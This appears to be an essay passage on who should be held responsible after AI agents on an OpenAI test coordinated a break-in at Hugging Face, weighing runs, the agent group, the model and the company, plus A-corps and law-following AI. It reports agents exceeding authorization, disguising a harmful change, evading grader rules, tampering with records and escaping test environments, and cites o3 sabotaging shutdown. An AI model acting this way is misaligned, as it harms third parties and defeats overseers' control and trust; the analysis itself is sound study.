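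There were also too many transcripts for a team of three to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. A court would be unlikely to let a suspect's twin summarize the evidence in the same way. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent disguised a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project as a harmless one. A second analysis agent, asked to review the first one's account, suggested it might have made the change sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved it. The investigators caught no deliberate lies by the analysis agents but could not rule them out.

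### Each run as the accused

If each run is responsible for its own actions, there are about 700 accused. The evidence distinguishes them fairly well, since the investigators could trace almost any message to the run that wrote it. Some runs organised the attack, while others joined late or did little. One limited what it did because it considered rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines a serious ethical risk. Another worked out what was going on, judged it malicious and did not take part. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

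Many of the others understood that they were going too far. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). A human intruder who wrote that down would have trouble claiming an honest mistake.

The runs are over. Someone with the model and a stored transcript could in principle resume one and question it, but OpenAI had locked away the model behind about 95% of the agents. Ending a run would also be a strange punishment, because some agents chose to end theirs. The group sometimes wanted information that it could get only if an agent took a step likely to ruin its own task. Agents with little budget left came under pressure to volunteer, and several did. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its own chances were probably close to nothing.

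### The group as the accused

The 1,200 agents behaved in some ways like an organisation. They had coordinators, a division of labour, and rules for putting work on hold or vetoing a plan. These rules occasionally restrained them. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access but worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the others to consent or veto. Wijk and colleagues report that ethical constraints stopped the agents from going ahead. At other times the rules were a formality, as when an agent announced a risky step, allowed about forty seconds for objections, and carried on when nobody replied.

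The law can already hold groups responsible. A company is legally responsible for what its staff do at work, and under American conspiracy law a member can be guilty of crimes that other members commit to further the plan. The board would be good evidence in such a case because it shows who proposed what, who agreed and who gave the orders.

It is much less clear who belonged to the group. An agent might have joined the board only for help with its own task, and the agent that refused to take part had also read the messages. The group had no property to pay a fine with and no officer to speak for it, since all eleven agents the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July. Deleting the board would break up the group, but OpenAI had already deleted the June board, without meaning it as a punishment, and other agents built a new one within two days.

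### The model as the accused

The model persists after every run has ended, because its weights stay the same. But the incident involved two models. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal research model drove most of it, and Wijk and colleagues put that model's share of the agents at about 95%. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5%.

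Engineers could test the model by giving fresh runs an impossible task, with and without a message board, and counting how many join an attack. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with the internal model. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. That was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it also denied the investigators their most useful source of evidence. If OpenAI has kept the model, as it says, someone could still run the tests later.

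The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says a fuller inquiry would ask whether particular training runs rewarded this kind of behaviour or it appeared unexpectedly, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months. The August investigation did not cover these questions, but they are the most important ones if the model is the accused.

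The model is also the only candidate for blame in the software that a sanction could lastingly change, though its developer would have to make the change. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes changes to training. But blaming a model can implicate all its runs. While a few dozen runs of GPT-5.6 Sol were attacking Hugging Face, others were presumably doing unrelated work for users. The agent that refused to join was very probably a run of one of the same two models as the attackers. Blaming the model makes sense as a claim that its runs are too likely to do this under certain conditions, but less sense as a claim that all of them are guilty.

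### The company as the accused

OpenAI chose to run the test with reduced safeguards and on shared software that let the agents see one another's activity. It has records, money, and staff who remember what they decided, so it can be both questioned and fined, unlike the other three.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the shared software caused an outage, which led to the security investigation. The company restarted the tests three days later. Under the standard that Canada's Parliament wrote after Matthew Brown's case, responsibility would depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it. By July OpenAI could hardly call the agents' behaviour unforeseeable,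 though it may not have foreseen an attack on another company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to give models the goals their developers intend) as of security.

Treating OpenAI as the accused is difficult because it holds nearly all the evidence. It set the dates that the outside investigators could examine, and they had to agree their seven questions with it. It could also remove unpublished information, and it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Another LessWrong commenter wanted a neutral body with the access of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and say their report mentions every important omission.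 They also admit that some of their editorial decisions took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. This is a good reason not to let such inquiries depend on a company's invitation.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss the problem of who the accused is at greater length in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a householder in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to speed up his internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later FBI agents arrive, because his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI systems no longer exist, and nobody admits to having run the one that approved the connection. They ask how many AI actors there are in this story, and there is no obvious answer.

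Thin identity links each action of an AI system to the human being or company behind it, much as banks must know who their customers are. In the Hugging Face case this was easy, once OpenAI had realised that the intruders were its own agents. It would have been hard if a stranger had downloaded a model and rented computers under a false name. Users may also prefer agents that are hard to trace, since that protects the users if something goes wrong.

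Thick identity means identifying the AI itself, by sorting models, copies and runs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a sanction falls on the thing whose behaviour it is meant to change. Arbel and colleagues explain the need for this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to restrain Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes. Only punishing both will deter them, so the law has to treat them as one.

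Locke's twins example was about justice. Arbel and colleagues care more about deterrence, so they count agents by whose success each one wants.

The July transcripts show how hard that would be to settle. The agents that gave up their own tasks for the others resemble the second pair of twins. But the agent that first suggested a way for finished runs to send back information about the grader removed its version just before handing in its work, because that version might spoil its result. Another promised to sacrifice its task, then tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have gone ahead only after a fellow agent pressed it to keep its word. So on this test, the number of agents could change during an afternoon. The investigators could also read the agents' own reasoning, which a court might not be able to do.

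What a model counts as itself can also affect its behaviour. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research on OpenAI's older model o3, which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more when told that this was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. They may, but models respond to small changes of wording for many reasons, so this is weak evidence.

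### The Algorithmic Corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid counting by creating a new kind of company, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp. AI systems would run it, and the law would require its human owners to disclose their ownership. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and an AI manager holding it could act for the company and issue narrower permissions to other AI systems. If the hosting firm owned an A-corp, its AI manager might let the Monday run delete old backups but not spend money or touch customers' folders. Anyone dealing with the A-corp would check the permission, without needing to know whether Tuesday's run was the same agent as Monday's. If the A-corp caused damage, the victim could sue it and take its money. The owners would normally lose only what they had put in, though a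 court could make them pay more if, for example, they had left the company with too little money.

This is also meant to solve the thick problem. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the holder of the key has a reason to share control only with systems with the same goals. A careless A-corp would lose its assets and fail. Arbel and colleagues argue that, over time, the survivors would act like single agents with steady goals and respond to the threat of damages as companies do.

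One part of this looks more plausible after July. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off something it hadn't intended. Agents then began signing their messages with digital keys, though nobody had told them to. At least 19 of them published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. But a signature proved only that the same key had signed two messages, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying it. An A-corp would add a public register that links the key to an owner, which the board lacked.

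Acts that nobody signs are harder to trace to an A-corp. An A-corp's permissions work when the other party asks to see them, as a bank would before making a payment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's credentials and would have had no reason to present their own, so the record of signed acts would not have included the break-in. An investigator would again have to rely on logs and transcripts to try to link the agents to an A-corp.

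The agents in July responded to incentives, as Arbel and colleagues' proposal requires. They expected the grader to fail them for getting the flag the wrong way, and some even warned newcomers not to look at the flags. But in at least a fifth of the transcripts, the agent showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of its work. People often cover their tracks too, which is why a fine deters only those who think they will be caught. An A-corp with money to lose might train its staff to be honest, or it might become very good at deleting logs. And if it caused a disaster, its assets might cover only a small part of the damage, even if its bankruptcy deterred other A-corps.

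### Leaving the AI out

Many legal scholars think the law doesn't need to identify the AI. Jack Balkin has argued that since the law doesn't treat robots and AI systems as bearing responsibility, its main question when they cause harm is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings". Deven Desai and Mark Riedl likewise think responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy agents. On this view, OpenAI is the only one of the four possible defendants that should be held responsible, and its responsibility covers everything the others did.

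Arbel and colleagues reply with the example of a Walmart employee who commits murder. They argue that it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, because the company may have known nothing, whereas the employee could have chosen not to kill. They think AI agents will often be in the employee's position, because watching an agent's every step would cost more than the agent saves.

The comparison with an employer works better for a firm that rents an agent than for the company that made it. The hosting firm's manager can't see inside the model, but OpenAI had the transcripts, could have used software to read them as the agents worked, and can retrain the model. Walmart can do nothing comparable to its staff. The employee also goes to prison and will remember why. A run lacks this "consequence reception", and changing the legal form of the run's employer doesn't supply it. It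 therefore seems right that the developer should be held responsible for incidents like the one in July. The case is weaker when the developer is unknown, has no money, or has published the weights for anyone to use.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law give AI agents duties without making them legal persons or giving them rights. Developers would build agents to obey those duties and to refuse users' instructions to break the law.

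The proposal would fill a gap in the July case, because many computer crimes require intent and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended a break-in. If the agents themselves had a duty not to enter other people's systems, a court could ask whether their conduct would have broken the law if a person had done it, and then hold the company responsible, as an employer is for its staff. This is an inference about how the proposal might work, not a claim about current law. The court also wouldn't need to decide whether identical agents are one or many, because the duty would apply to all of them, as a speed limit applies to every car on the road.

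A duty does nothing by itself, though. The ExploitGym instructions plainly told the agents to use only the intended weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length while working out how to get around it. The proposal therefore depends on training that makes agents behave more like the agent that refused, and on someone with money being liable when it fails.

### One body and one life

The earlier cases don't help to choose among the four defendants, because no court had to make that choice. Each man's body connected him to what he had done, whatever had happened to his memory. Wilson's judges disagreed about whether he could have a fair trial, but they all knew he was the man from the wrecked car. Madison's lawyers argued about what he understood, but didn't dispute that he was the man Alabama had convicted.

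Margo's case is the closest analogy, since Dresser asked whether the woman with dementia was still the woman who had signed the directive. But the younger and older Margo lived at different times in one body, so they could not have argued with each other about the antibiotics. Two runs of a model can exist at the same time and disagree, as the agent that refused disagreed with the ones around it.

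Human twins raise part of the problem. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not tell which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. Although it could not identify the father, it knew that there were two men, that only one of them was the father, and that each would go on living with the order.

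That question can arise for an agent even when its log is perfect. Suppose the hosting firm's manager resumes the Monday run by loading its full text, and a colleague in another office does the same a minute later. Both new runs continue from the deletion of the Hartley archive, and each would have equal reason to write "I deleted it". The repaired version of Locke's rule, which follows chains of overlapping memory, connects both to the Monday run equally well. If one then apologises to Mrs Hartley and the other insists that the archive was worthless, she cannot tell from the cases of Wilson, Madison or Margo which of them is speaking for the run that deleted it.
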